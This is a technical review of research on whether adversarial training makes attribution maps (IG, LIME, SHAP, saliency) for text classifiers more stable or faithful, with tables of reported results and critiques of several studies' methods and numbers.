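Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved a bound of this kind. Let $n(x) = \nabla f(x) / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$ be the gradient's direction. For two nearby inputs with the same output,

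$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature. The researchers also showed how much freedom a fixed output leaves. They altered images slightly so that a network's explanation matched an arbitrary target, such as the explanation of a different picture. This worked for six attribution methods, while the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Requiring an explanation attack to preserve the classifier's confidence therefore does not force the explanations to agree, at least in image networks.

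Their remedy replaces each ReLU unit with a smooth version, softplus, when computing the map. Since $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, the remedy applies directly to the two-word classifier. With the smoothing parameter at 1, close to the value they recommend, the first word's share of the gradient falls from 52% to 48% after the swap, compared with 100% to 0% without smoothing. But the smoothed classifier scores the original review 2.64 instead of 2.0, so the steadier map explains a somewhat different function.

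Adversarial training may still reduce curvature. The first-order formula is accurate only for small shifts and smooth functions, as *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) notes, and curvature enters the worst-case loss through terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, count adversarial training among the methods that control curvature. In their image experiments, training with a larger learning rate also made gradient maps more robust. A fair comparison of a standard and an adversarially trained classifier should therefore use the same learning rate for both, or tune it equally carefully. The larger learning rate often did not make attention weights more robust. Attention weights can shift further when a layer can concentrate on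 a few tokens, and a larger learning rate makes such concentration easier.

Embedding-space training guarantees nothing about the loss or its slope at synonyms beyond the radius $\varepsilon$. Word-substitution training evaluates the loss at real synonyms, but the loss can be nearly equal at a word and its synonym and still have quite different slopes there.

LIME's scores depend more directly on predictions because LIME uses only the classifier's outputs. If all shortened versions of a text count equally, a word's LIME score is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. A swap that changes each of these outputs by at most $\eta$ therefore cannot change any score by more than $2\eta$. In the two-word example, the largest output change is 0.2 and the largest score change is 0.15. Stable predictions on the shortened texts therefore make LIME's scores stable, though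 the ranking of words with close scores can still change. However, ordinary adversarial training covers complete texts, so it gives little assurance that predictions will be stable on texts with half their words missing.

### Adding noise to the output instead of the input

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine experimentally whether the classifier or the attribution method causes an explanation to change. An altered input passes through both, so they left the input unchanged and added random noise to the classifier's output probabilities. If the explanations still changed, the attribution method would be the cause. For comparison, they also added noise to the word embeddings, at levels chosen to give similar accuracy.

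Tang and colleagues tested LIME and two versions of SHAP on three kinds of classifier, including BERT, and four datasets. As the embedding noise increased, the Kendall correlation with the original explanation fell clearly. Under output noise, neither the correlation nor the overlap of the top five words changed at any noise level. They concluded that the classifier is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

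That conclusion depends on how they drew the noise. LIME queries the classifier on many shortened texts, 200 per explanation in this study. The paper's formula for the noisy probability of class $k$ is

$$\tilde{P}_k = \frac{P_k + \epsilon_k}{\sum_i (P_i + \epsilon_i)} = \frac{P_k + \epsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \epsilon_i}$$

The noise $\epsilon_k$ is indexed by class but not by shortened text, and the paper does not say whether each text received a new draw. If all 200 shared one draw, the noise only added a constant to every probability and divided them all by the same number. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that LIME's scores are linear in the classifier's output. The added constant therefore goes into the intercept of LIME's linear model, and the division rescales all the word scores equally.

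For example, suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for "great film", 0.8 for "great", 0.5 for "film" and 0.4 for an empty text. LIME with equal weights gives 0.4 to "great" and 0.1 to "film". If we add noise of 0.3 to "positive" and 0.1 to "negative" for every text and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, both scores shrink by a factor of 1.4, to 0.29 and 0.07. Dividing by a positive number preserves the ranking, however good or bad the explanation is. A gradient map would also keep its ranking, since adding a constant does not affect a derivative.

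Drawing separate noise for each text should have scrambled many of the word rankings. The strongest noise had a variance of 1, on probabilities that lie between 0 and 1. With 200 samples, this would give each word score a random error of roughly $2/\sqrt{200} = 0.14$ before any rescaling, whereas the average score in a 20-word sentence whose words all favour the predicted class can be only about 0.05. The unchanged results therefore suggest that the texts shared their noise. Even with shared noise, two classes and a variance of 1 would make the divisor negative in about a quarter of draws, which would reverse the ranking. The paper does not explain how it handled such cases.

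If the noise was shared, the result follows from algebra and isn't evidence of what causes instability. In a second, more informative test, the researchers simulated LIME's regression for 20-word sentences and computed its condition number, which limits how much the regression can magnify a relative error in the outputs. The condition number was below 7 in all 500 simulations and mostly below 13 for sentences of up to 40 words, while the usual warning level is 30. So LIME's regression is fairly well conditioned on short texts, but IMDB reviews average 268 words. Neither test included gradient saliency or IG, the methods most sensitive to curvature.

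### A classifier that shows which words it used

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence that the classifier itself can change in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a rationalization model that selects about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence and predicts the sentiment from those words alone, so we can tell which words it used without an attribution method.

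They then adapted TextFooler to search for synonym swaps that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the prediction. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original when comparing selections. With 10% of the words changed, the average overlap between the two selections was an F1 score of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 31.8% of the sentences, the attack found a version whose selection shared no word with the original one. This share rose to 50.5% with 20% of the words changed. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average overlap was 0.43 to 0.52 with 10% of the words changed.

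The classifier did base these predictions on different words, so it would be a mistake to blame an attribution method for the changed explanations. However, the experiment had no random-swap baseline, and a model trained to select a few words may switch between them more readily than an ordinary BERT classifier, which can use all the words at once. The experiment shows that the classifier can cause an explanation to change, but not how often this happens.

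Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on adversarially trained classifiers and excluding low-confidence predictions, so that the classifier's reasoning is more likely to be similar for similar texts. This should help when the standard model is erratic. But the two-word classifier would pass both filters, since its confidence is 88% before the swap and 87% after it.

### Identical training from a different starting point

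Maps can also change for the same text when only the random start of training differs. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers with the same data, pretrained encoder and settings, varying only the random starting weights of the added classification layers. The two models in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of their predictions, depending on the dataset and encoder.

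The researchers then compared the top quarter of the tokens in each pair of maps, using only texts on which the models agreed. They also compared each trained model with a copy whose classification layers they had reset to random values. The table gives the average Jaccard index over four datasets and four encoders, in percent. Two random selections would score about 14.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset copy |
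|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| IG | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

The gradient saliency explanations of a trained model were as similar to those of its reset copy as to those of another trained model. This is not clear evidence that the method failed, because some of the high overlap in the last column may reflect a shared encoder. The reset copy kept the first model's encoder, including any layers that training had adjusted, while the second trained model had adjusted its own. SHAP, which relies on outputs, clearly separated the two cases.

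For one film review that both models classified as positive, their top six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn". One model's list also included "substance" and "coloring", and the other's included "heart" and "suspense". Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as a possible cause, since several words in a review can support the same class. If so, each model may rely on a different word, much as the two-word classifier switches between $a$ and $b$.

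Gradient saliency and IG depend only on the function a model computes, so two models with exactly the same outputs on every possible input would have identical maps. If the maps differ, the functions must differ somewhere near the text, even if the predicted labels agree. This suggests that the explanations change because the models differ. Zafar and colleagues call the models almost functionally equivalent, however, and the methods may magnify differences too small to matter to a user.

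*More Than Words* repeats the test with scores for whole sentences and finds that these usually agree better between models than token scores do. This fits the redundancy explanation, because moving credit between two words in a sentence does not change the sentence's total. But texts contain far fewer sentences than tokens, so more of the agreement could be due to chance.

Later studies trained many more models. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-style model, to separate news from opinion articles. Models trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy, but their explanations varied. A logistic regression on linguistic features was slightly less accurate, but training always produced the same model and therefore the same explanations.

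In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per task and compared those with equivalent accuracy. When the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other, the models' explanations agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", the explanations for the second class had an average correlation of only about 0.7 with the mean explanation. The evidence for that class was the absence of "John", which a map can't highlight. Both studies used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. The maps depend on the network's internal layers as well as its outputs, so they can differ between models that behave identically.

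Comparing one standard model with one adversarially trained model is therefore not enough to show that adversarial training changed the explanations. Zafar and colleagues trained two standard BERT models on SST-2 with different seeds, and the models' IG maps overlapped by 53% on average. If the maps of a standard and an adversarially trained model also overlapped by 53%, adversarial training might have had no effect on them. Training several models of each kind lets researchers compare the effect of the training method with the variation between seeds.

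### Tracing a single change

A developer with one suspicious pair of texts can narrow down the cause with a few checks.

| Check | Result that implicates the method or measure | Result that implicates the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a LIME or SHAP map on the unchanged text with a new random seed | The map changes as much as it did after the swap | The map stays nearly the same |
| Increase the number of IG steps | The difference between the two maps shrinks | The difference remains |
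| Compare the maps by both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation | Only the Pearson correlation falls | Both fall |
| Delete the top words from both texts, singly and together | Deletion has the same effects in both texts | The effects change as the map does |

The third check catches maps whose scores are nearly equal. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable for such maps. The scores (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a Pearson correlation of −1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Cosine similarity can stay high for unrelated maps when neither has negative scores, so this check is useful only when the scores within a map are nearly equal.

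Deleting words together reveals redundancy that single deletions miss. In the original two-word review, deleting the first word lowers the score by 0.1 and deleting the second has no effect, so both look unimportant, but deleting both lowers the score by 2.0. After the swap, the deletion that matters is that of the second word, and deleting both lowers the score by 1.9. The classifier has moved from one sufficient word to the other. Ju and colleagues point out that deletion scores are themselves a kind of attribution, but the check takes little compute because a 20-word sentence has only 190 pairs of words.

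## Whether word-substitution training makes attributions more stable

Three papers report how stable attribution maps are in classifiers trained on word substitutions, and their results disagree. In Sinha and colleagues' ExplainFooler experiments, an adversarially trained BERT usually had less stable maps than two other models. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness*, compared four kinds of network with and without adversarial training and found that stability rose about as often as it fell. In Ivankay and colleagues' DARE experiments on medical text, stability rose in nearly every comparison.

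| | Sinha and colleagues | Chen and Ji | Ivankay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | BERT | LSTM, CNN, BERT, DeBERTa | Three transformers, one per medical dataset |
| Compared with | DistilBERT and RoBERTa | Standard versions of the same networks | Standard versions of the same networks |
| Attack used in training | TextFooler | TextFooler or PWWS | A2T with a masked language model |
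| Goal of the attack used in testing | Change the map, keep the class | Change the class | Change the map, keep the class |
| Share of words changed | Up to 50% | As many as the attack needs | Up to 5%, or 0.5% for discharge summaries |
| Main measure | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Cosine similarity |

### An adversarially trained BERT without a standard one

Sinha and colleagues chose three models that they expected to differ in robustness, partly to learn whether the classifier or the attribution method makes explanations fragile. They downloaded ready-made DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers but trained BERT themselves on adversarial examples, which they made by using TextFooler to attack all the SST-2 training sentences and 10,000 training texts each from AG News and IMDB. They did not test a BERT model with standard training.

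The table gives the average Spearman correlation between IG maps when fewer than 10% of the words changed. The first number is for altered sentences picked at random, and the second is for the attack with the L2 goal.

| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.53 |
| AG News | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.38 |
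| IMDB | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.45 |

The adversarially trained BERT also had the lowest IG correlations when more of the words changed. But more than half of its gap to either model already appeared under random swaps, so its maps were sensitive to synonyms in general, not only to the most damaging ones. On AG News, for example, it trailed DistilBERT by 0.23 under random swaps and 0.43 under attack.

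Its predictions were steadier than DistilBERT's. After four swaps on SST-2, its average confidence had fallen from 0.97 to 0.91, and DistilBERT's from 0.97 to 0.82. Yet its maps changed more than DistilBERT's, which fits the earlier argument that stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98.

The LIME results are less uniform. On SST-2, the adversarially trained BERT was again the least stable under attack, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.64 for DistilBERT and 0.59 for RoBERTa. On AG News it was the most stable, with 0.70 against 0.65 and 0.58. But when the attack targeted the location of mass and changed 40% to 50% of the words, its correlation was 0.26, the lowest of the three. LIME's own noise may also have affected these results.

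Some of the published numbers need checking. For LIME on SST-2, the paper prints the same values as rank correlations and as overlaps between the top halves of the two maps, so one table must be a copy of the other. On AG News, the IG maps of the adversarially trained BERT shared only 19% to 24% of their top-half words after the heavier attacks with the L2 goal. Two unrelated maps would share about half, so an overlap of 19% implies a largely reversed ranking. That is hard to reconcile with the positive average correlations reported for the same attacks, even though the researchers counted negative correlations as zero.

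The more serious problem is the lack of a standard BERT to compare against. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa differ in size or pretraining, and different people fine-tuned them, so BERT's attribution maps might have been the least stable even without adversarial training.

### Four networks with and without adversarial training

Chen and Ji compared adversarially trained versions of four networks with their standard versions. The networks were an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) that processes runs of three to five words, BERT and DeBERTa. The datasets were SST-2, IMDB, AG News and TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six types. For adversarial training, they attacked the current model, trained it on the original and adversarial examples together, and repeated this three to five times. They did this separately with TextFooler and PWWS.

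They attacked each model on the test texts, compared the IG maps of each original and its altered version for each class, and averaged over the classes. The table gives the Kendall correlation for the standard model and then for the adversarially trained one. It leaves out FLAT, the paper's own method, which trains word importance directly.

| Network and attack | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
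| LSTM, TextFooler | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.51 |
| CNN, TextFooler | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| BERT, TextFooler | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| DeBERTa, TextFooler | 0.64 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| LSTM, PWWS | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
| CNN, PWWS | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.71 → 0.76 |
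| BERT, PWWS | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.45 |
| DeBERTa, PWWS | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.73 → 0.64 |

The correlation rises in 14 of the 32 comparisons, falls in 12 and stays the same in 6, and the average change is almost zero. For the LSTM and CNN, it rises in 10 of 16 comparisons and falls in 3, but for BERT and DeBERTa, it rises in 4 of 16 and falls in 9.

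The other measurements show the same split:

| Rises / falls / ties | LSTM and CNN | BERT and DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| IG, Kendall correlation | 10 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 9 / 3 |
| IG, overlap of the top five words | 11 / 3 / 2 | 4 / 10 / 2 |
| LIME, Kendall correlation | 10 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 8 / 6 |

These rows are not independent evidence, because they describe the same trained models. Even for the first row alone, if the 32 comparisons were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. They are not independent, because the comparisons for both attacks use the same datasets and standard models. The effects are also small. On average, the IG correlation rises by 0.02 for the LSTM and CNN and falls by 0.02 for the two transformers. The LIME correlations for standard BERT and DeBERTa were only 0.07 to 0.22, so they had little room to fall.

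Adversarial training often failed to stabilise maps even when it made the model more robust, so weak robustness gains can't explain the results as a whole. In 13 of the 32 comparisons, accuracy under attack rose by at least ten percentage points. The IG correlation rose in 4 of those, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 2. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 11.84% to 30.67%, yet its correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.25, the largest drop in the table. Weak robustness gains could still explain BERT's result on SST-2, where accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 4.72% to 5.60%.

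One of Chen and Ji's examples shows an unstable attribution map behind a correct prediction. TextFooler changes "treat" to "cure" in the review "jacquot's tosca is a treat". The standard LSTM changes its prediction to "negative". The adversarially trained LSTM still predicts "positive", but its most important word changes from "treat" to "is". Chen and Ji regard this as a sign of weakness because the new prediction depends on a word without sentiment. However, "cure" is a synonym only of the verb "treat", and the review uses the noun, so a change in the map is reasonable. The weakness is that the model uses "is" as evidence for a positive review.

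### Medical text

Ivankay and colleagues fine-tuned standard and A2T-trained versions of three pretrained transformers: BioLinkBERT for cancer abstracts, RoBERTa for drug reviews and Clinical-Longformer for discharge summaries. They then attacked the models' attribution maps with DARE. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and altered maps, first for the standard model and then for the adversarially trained one, with the robustness constant $r(s)$ in brackets. A lower constant means greater stability.

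| Method | Cancer abstracts | Drug reviews | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.67 → 0.81 (0.76 → 0.45) | 0.89 → 0.91 (0.69 → 0.45) | 0.35 → 0.44 (3.1 → 1.9) |
| DeepLIFT | −0.09 → 0.09 (2.6 → 2.2) | 0.25 → 0.36 (4.1 → 3.7) | 0.08 → 0.12 (2.9 → 1.9) |
| IG | 0.06 → 0.46 (2.2 → 1.3) | 0.48 → 0.49 (3.3 → 2.8) | 0.00 → 0.00 (2.8 → 2.5) |
| Attention | 0.66 → 0.74 (0.77 → 0.59) | 0.72 → 0.78 (2.1 → 1.1) | 0.70 → 0.76 (0.94 → 0.63) |

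Cosine similarity rises in 11 of the 12 cells and stays the same in the other, and the robustness constant falls in all 12. But the benefit varies widely. For IG, cosine similarity rises by 0.40 on cancer abstracts, hardly at all on drug reviews and not at all on discharge summaries. The gain on cancer abstracts is the only one in the table larger than both of the reported standard deviations (0.27 and 0.23).

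The robustness constant makes the improvement look more even than it is. It divides the distance between the maps by the distance between the texts, so it also falls when the attack alters the text more. For IG on drug reviews, the distance between the maps is 0.26 for the standard model and 0.255 for the adversarially trained one. The text distance rises from 0.08 to 0.09, which accounts for nearly all of the constant's fall from 3.3 to 2.8. On discharge summaries, greater text distance accounts for all of the improvement in IG and most of the improvement in DeepLIFT. The extra distortion would be a real benefit if the attacker needed it to achieve the same result, but it may be incidental, because the published DARE algorithm picks each substitute by how much it changes the map, not by how well it preserves the meaning.

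Attribution maps can remain unstable after adversarial training. In one drug review, a patient complains that they "didn't feel much better or happier" on Zoloft. For the standard model, DARE changed "happier" to "anything", and the cosine similarity between the maps before and after the swap was −0.32. For the adversarially trained model, it changed "happier" to "stronger", and the similarity was −0.05. The adversarially trained model's maps differed less, but they still had almost nothing in common. Both models predicted the same class with full confidence before and after the swap.

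The two versions of each classifier also had different training settings. For cancer abstracts, Ivankay and colleagues trained the standard model for 50 epochs in batches of 128 texts and the adversarial one for 30 epochs in batches of 32, which gave the adversarial model more than twice as many weight updates. Using smaller batches at the same learning rate tends to act like raising the learning rate, which made gradient maps more robust in the image experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues. Part of the large IG gain might therefore come from the batch size. For discharge summaries, the learning rate was 40 times lower in adversarial training, which could have hidden a benefit.

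Here too, larger gains in predictive robustness did not come with larger gains in stability. On cancer abstracts, the F1 score under attack rose only from 0.61 to 0.63, while IG's cosine similarity rose by 0.40. On drug reviews, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.67, while the similarity rose by 0.01.

The results in Sinha and colleagues' ExplainFooler paper do not show that adversarial training makes attributions for text more robust, although Ivankay and colleagues cite the paper as having shown this. Sinha and colleagues did not include a standard BERT for comparison, and their adversarially trained BERT had the least stable integrated gradients (IG) maps of the three models.

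### Why the results differ

Architecture alone can't explain why the results differ. The medical classifiers are all transformers, and their maps became more stable, but the maps of BERT and DeBERTa, also transformers, more often became less stable in Chen and Ji's tests.

The choice of altered texts is a more likely cause. DARE has to preserve the predicted labels, whereas TextFooler and PWWS try to change them and usually succeed. TextFooler fooled Chen and Ji's adversarially trained BERT on about 94% of the SST-2 reviews that the model had classified correctly. Their correlation for this model is therefore based mainly on texts where the attack succeeded despite the training.

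It is also unclear whether a stable map is desirable for such pairs. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, argue that if a small edit changes the class, the model's reasoning must have changed, and a faithful explanation should change too. On this view, a high correlation in Chen and Ji's results could be a fault. But the argument does not require the whole map to change. If one swapped word caused the error, a faithful map might change mainly at that word.

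Averaging over changed and unchanged predictions together can create an apparent gain in stability. Suppose a network's attribution maps before and after an attack have a correlation of 0.6 when the predicted class stays the same and 0.3 when it changes. On IMDB, adversarial training raised the LSTM's accuracy under TextFooler from 0.16% to 29.18%. With these assumed correlations, that increase alone would raise the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.39, even though the maps are no more stable in either group. The measured average rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

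Another bias works in the opposite direction. TextFooler keeps replacing words until the predicted class changes or it runs out of words to try, so a more robust model tends to face more heavily altered texts. Under random swaps on SST-2, the IG correlation for Sinha and colleagues' adversarially trained BERT was 0.73 when less than 10% of the words changed and 0.42 when 20% to 30% did. This bias could explain why maps often became less stable in the models that gained the most robustness. Chen and Ji do not report how many words the attacks changed, so it is unclear which bias was larger.

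Chen and Ji's results help make up for the control missing from the ExplainFooler experiments. The two papers share two authors and use similar adversarial training. In Chen and Ji's table, standard BERT has the lowest correlation of the four standard networks in all eight settings, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.70 for DeBERTa. That gap is more than twice as large as any effect of adversarial training in the table. Under TextFooler, adversarial training lowered BERT's correlation by 0.02 on SST-2, 0.04 on IMDB and 0.14 on AG News. Sinha and colleagues' BERT trailed DistilBERT under attack by 0.12, 0.24 and 0.43 on the same datasets. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kendall correlations are usually smaller than Spearman correlations. But most of the gap with DistilBERT on SST-2 and IMDB probably comes from BERT itself, while adversarial training may have contributed more on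 AG News.

The medical experiments tested adversarial training under the most favourable conditions, because training and testing used the same masked language model to generate substitutes, tried the same number of candidates per word and had the same limit on the share of words changed. As with A2T-MLM, the models may have learned to ignore swaps that change the meaning. On ordinary cancer abstracts, adversarial training lowered recall from 0.89 to 0.82 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.78. These drops are consistent with a model that had stopped responding to some relevant words, but they could have other causes.

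The choice of measure probably matters less, except that some measures exaggerate instability by counting a synonym as a different word. Burger and colleagues found this with LIME, and *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) reports the same effect. But Chen and Ji's top-five overlap treats synonyms as the same word, and it shows the same mixed pattern as their rank correlation.

The exception is the cosine similarity that Ivankay and colleagues report. If adversarial training gave more words positive IG scores, cosine similarity would rise even between unrelated attribution maps. A Pearson correlation would show whether this happened on the cancer abstracts.

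Splitting words into pieces may also have affected Chen and Ji's results. Manna and Sett point out that ordinary rank correlations require lists of equal length, and the lengths differ when a substitute splits into more pieces than the original word. BERT and DeBERTa split words into pieces, whereas the LSTM and CNN read whole words. If the more robust transformers received more substitutes, and rarer ones, the rule for merging pieces could have lowered their correlations.

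Chen and Ji trained each model once per setting, so their results don't show how much the average stability score differs between standard models trained with different random seeds. If it typically differs by 0.05, most of the changes in their table could be due to the seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that when a language model was fine-tuned on SST-2 with five seeds, 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens had an unstable order in attention-based rankings. The paper calls this preliminary evidence, and it concerns attention, not IG.

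### Later tests

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) avoids two of these problems by excluding texts whose prediction changed and averaging results over five random seeds. The researchers trained a rationalization model with and without adversarial examples from earlier work, which had replaced words such as nouns, place names and numbers outside human-marked rationales. The datasets were film reviews and MultiRC, which contains questions about short passages.

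The attack inserted five groups of five tokens into each text. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the damage to the selected rationales. On film reviews, the attack damaged the version built on a GRU (a recurrent network similar to an LSTM) more after adversarial training than before.

This is evidence against a general benefit, but the model was trained on word substitutions and attacked with word insertions, and protection against one kind of edit often doesn't carry over to another. The measure was the relative drop in agreement with human-marked rationales, which can miss some changes, such as a model switching from one set of unmarked words to another. The paper warns that this score may not accurately reflect shifts in the rationale.

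No published study appears to compare standard and word-substitution-trained versions of larger language models. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measures attribution stability in three larger models by adding one token to the end of each prompt and comparing the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 0.45 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 0.44 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Each average covers only ten prompts. The three models differ in many ways besides their robustness, so these figures can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

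## Testing faithfulness across two models

The stability results do not show whether adversarial training makes explanations more faithful. Yoo and Qi ran a masking test on their A2T models and reported more faithful explanations. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, ran a larger masking test and found no consistent effect. Both studies used the test to compare classifiers, although it is better suited to comparing attribution methods on a single classifier.

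### The masking scores

Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for text $s$. Let $s_{-k}$ be the text without its $k$ highest-scored words, and $s_{+k}$ the text with only those words. Two common scores are

$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness}_k = p(s) - p(s_{-k}), \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}_k = p(s) - p(s_{+k})$$

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without the top words, and low sufficiency, because the top words alone nearly reproduce it. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages comprehensiveness as more words disappear:

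$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, p(s) - p(s_{-k}) \,\big]$$

One then averages over texts. Some versions divide by $K+1$ instead.

Fidelity ignores probabilities and waits for the predicted class to change. If text $m$ has $N_m$ tokens and the class flips after the $C_m$ highest-scored ones are masked, then over $M$ texts

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{C_m}{N_m}$$

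If a text's class never flips, $C_m$ is set to $N_m$ and the text contributes zero. Palikhe and colleagues describe two related scores, the fraction $C_m / N_m$ itself, where lower is better, and the share of predictions that change when only the top word is removed.

Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have also used completeness, the match between the sum of the scores and the change in output, as a measure of faithfulness. IG satisfies completeness for every classifier, so completeness can't distinguish a standard model from an adversarially trained one.

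An example from Crothers and colleagues shows how the masking scores behave. A sentiment classifier is 99.1% confident that "The beautiful images and solemn words" is positive, and IG ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. The table gives the confidence in "positive" as the words are replaced with an "unknown" token, and then as they are deleted instead.

| Words removed | Unknown token | Deletion |
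|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| beautiful, images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| … and "The" | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| … and "and" | 94.8 | 94.6 |

For the same map and classifier, the AOPC over these five steps is 9.8 percentage points when words are replaced with the unknown token and 4.7 when they are deleted. Fidelity is zero in both cases because the predicted class never changes. The map still looks reasonable, since confidence is lowest exactly when its top three words are gone. The score is poor because this classifier labels even the single word "words" as positive.

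### A2T models and LIME

Yoo and Qi computed LIME explanations for 1,000 random test texts from each of three sentiment datasets, then deleted the words ranked highest. The table gives the AOPC in percentage points, first for BERT and then for RoBERTa. The last two rows show the control models trained on ordinary rewritten texts. SSMBA is the second rewriting method.

| Training (BERT / RoBERTa) | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
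|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.78 / 0.35 | 33.43 / 0.01 | 12.78 / −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 / 0.43 | 34.25 / 0.45 | 13.18 / −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 / 0.09 | 32.17 / −0.12 | 11.14 / −1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 / 0.26 | 32.21 / 0.05 | 10.94 / −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 / −0.04 | 0.39 / 0.05 | 11.10 / −1.06 |

A2T raised BERT's score on all three datasets. The variant with a masked language model raised it on IMDB and lowered it on the other two. The controls all scored below standard BERT, so extra training text alone doesn't explain the A2T gains.

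Only the IMDB gain of 2.96 points is large enough to take seriously, and even that is less than twice the 1.76-point shift caused there by back-translation, which does not involve adversarial examples. The gains on MR and Yelp are 0.82 and 0.40 points, while back-translation moved the Yelp score by 1.68 points.

Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. Back-translated BERT scored 0.39 on MR, compared with 33.43 for standard BERT, although the two models were almost equally accurate (85.65% and 85.40%). RoBERTa scored close to zero throughout, which led Yoo and Qi to suggest that it might be less interpretable than BERT. But any classifier gives one fixed output once all the words are removed. If it originally predicted two classes equally often, that output gives the predicted classes an average probability of 50%, so a fully confident classifier must have lost 50 points on average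 by then. MR's sentences are short, so removing the words that matter should cause much of that loss. An average loss of 0.01 points suggests that LIME failed to find those words in RoBERTa, or that something went wrong in the test.

### Thirty-two adversarially trained models

Crothers and colleagues measured the fidelity of IG maps. They took standard BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from TCAB, a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers. The classifiers were for four datasets: SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments labelled for toxicity (WikiToxic and Civil Comments). For each classifier, they trained four adversarial versions on equal parts original and altered texts, using a different attack for each version. TextFooler and Genetic replace words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug and HotFlip change characters.

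The table gives fidelity on unaltered texts. The second column is the share of texts on which the standard model's prediction never flipped, however many tokens were masked.

| Classifier | Never flipped | Standard | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 35% | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.479 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 36% | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.420 | 0.477 |
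| BERT, climate | 6% | 0.678 | 0.658 | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| RoBERTa, climate | 14% | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.697 |
| BERT, WikiToxic | 9% | 0.304 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.412 | 0.624 |
| RoBERTa, WikiToxic | 86% | 0.118 | 0.514 | 0.474 | 0.280 | 0.613 |
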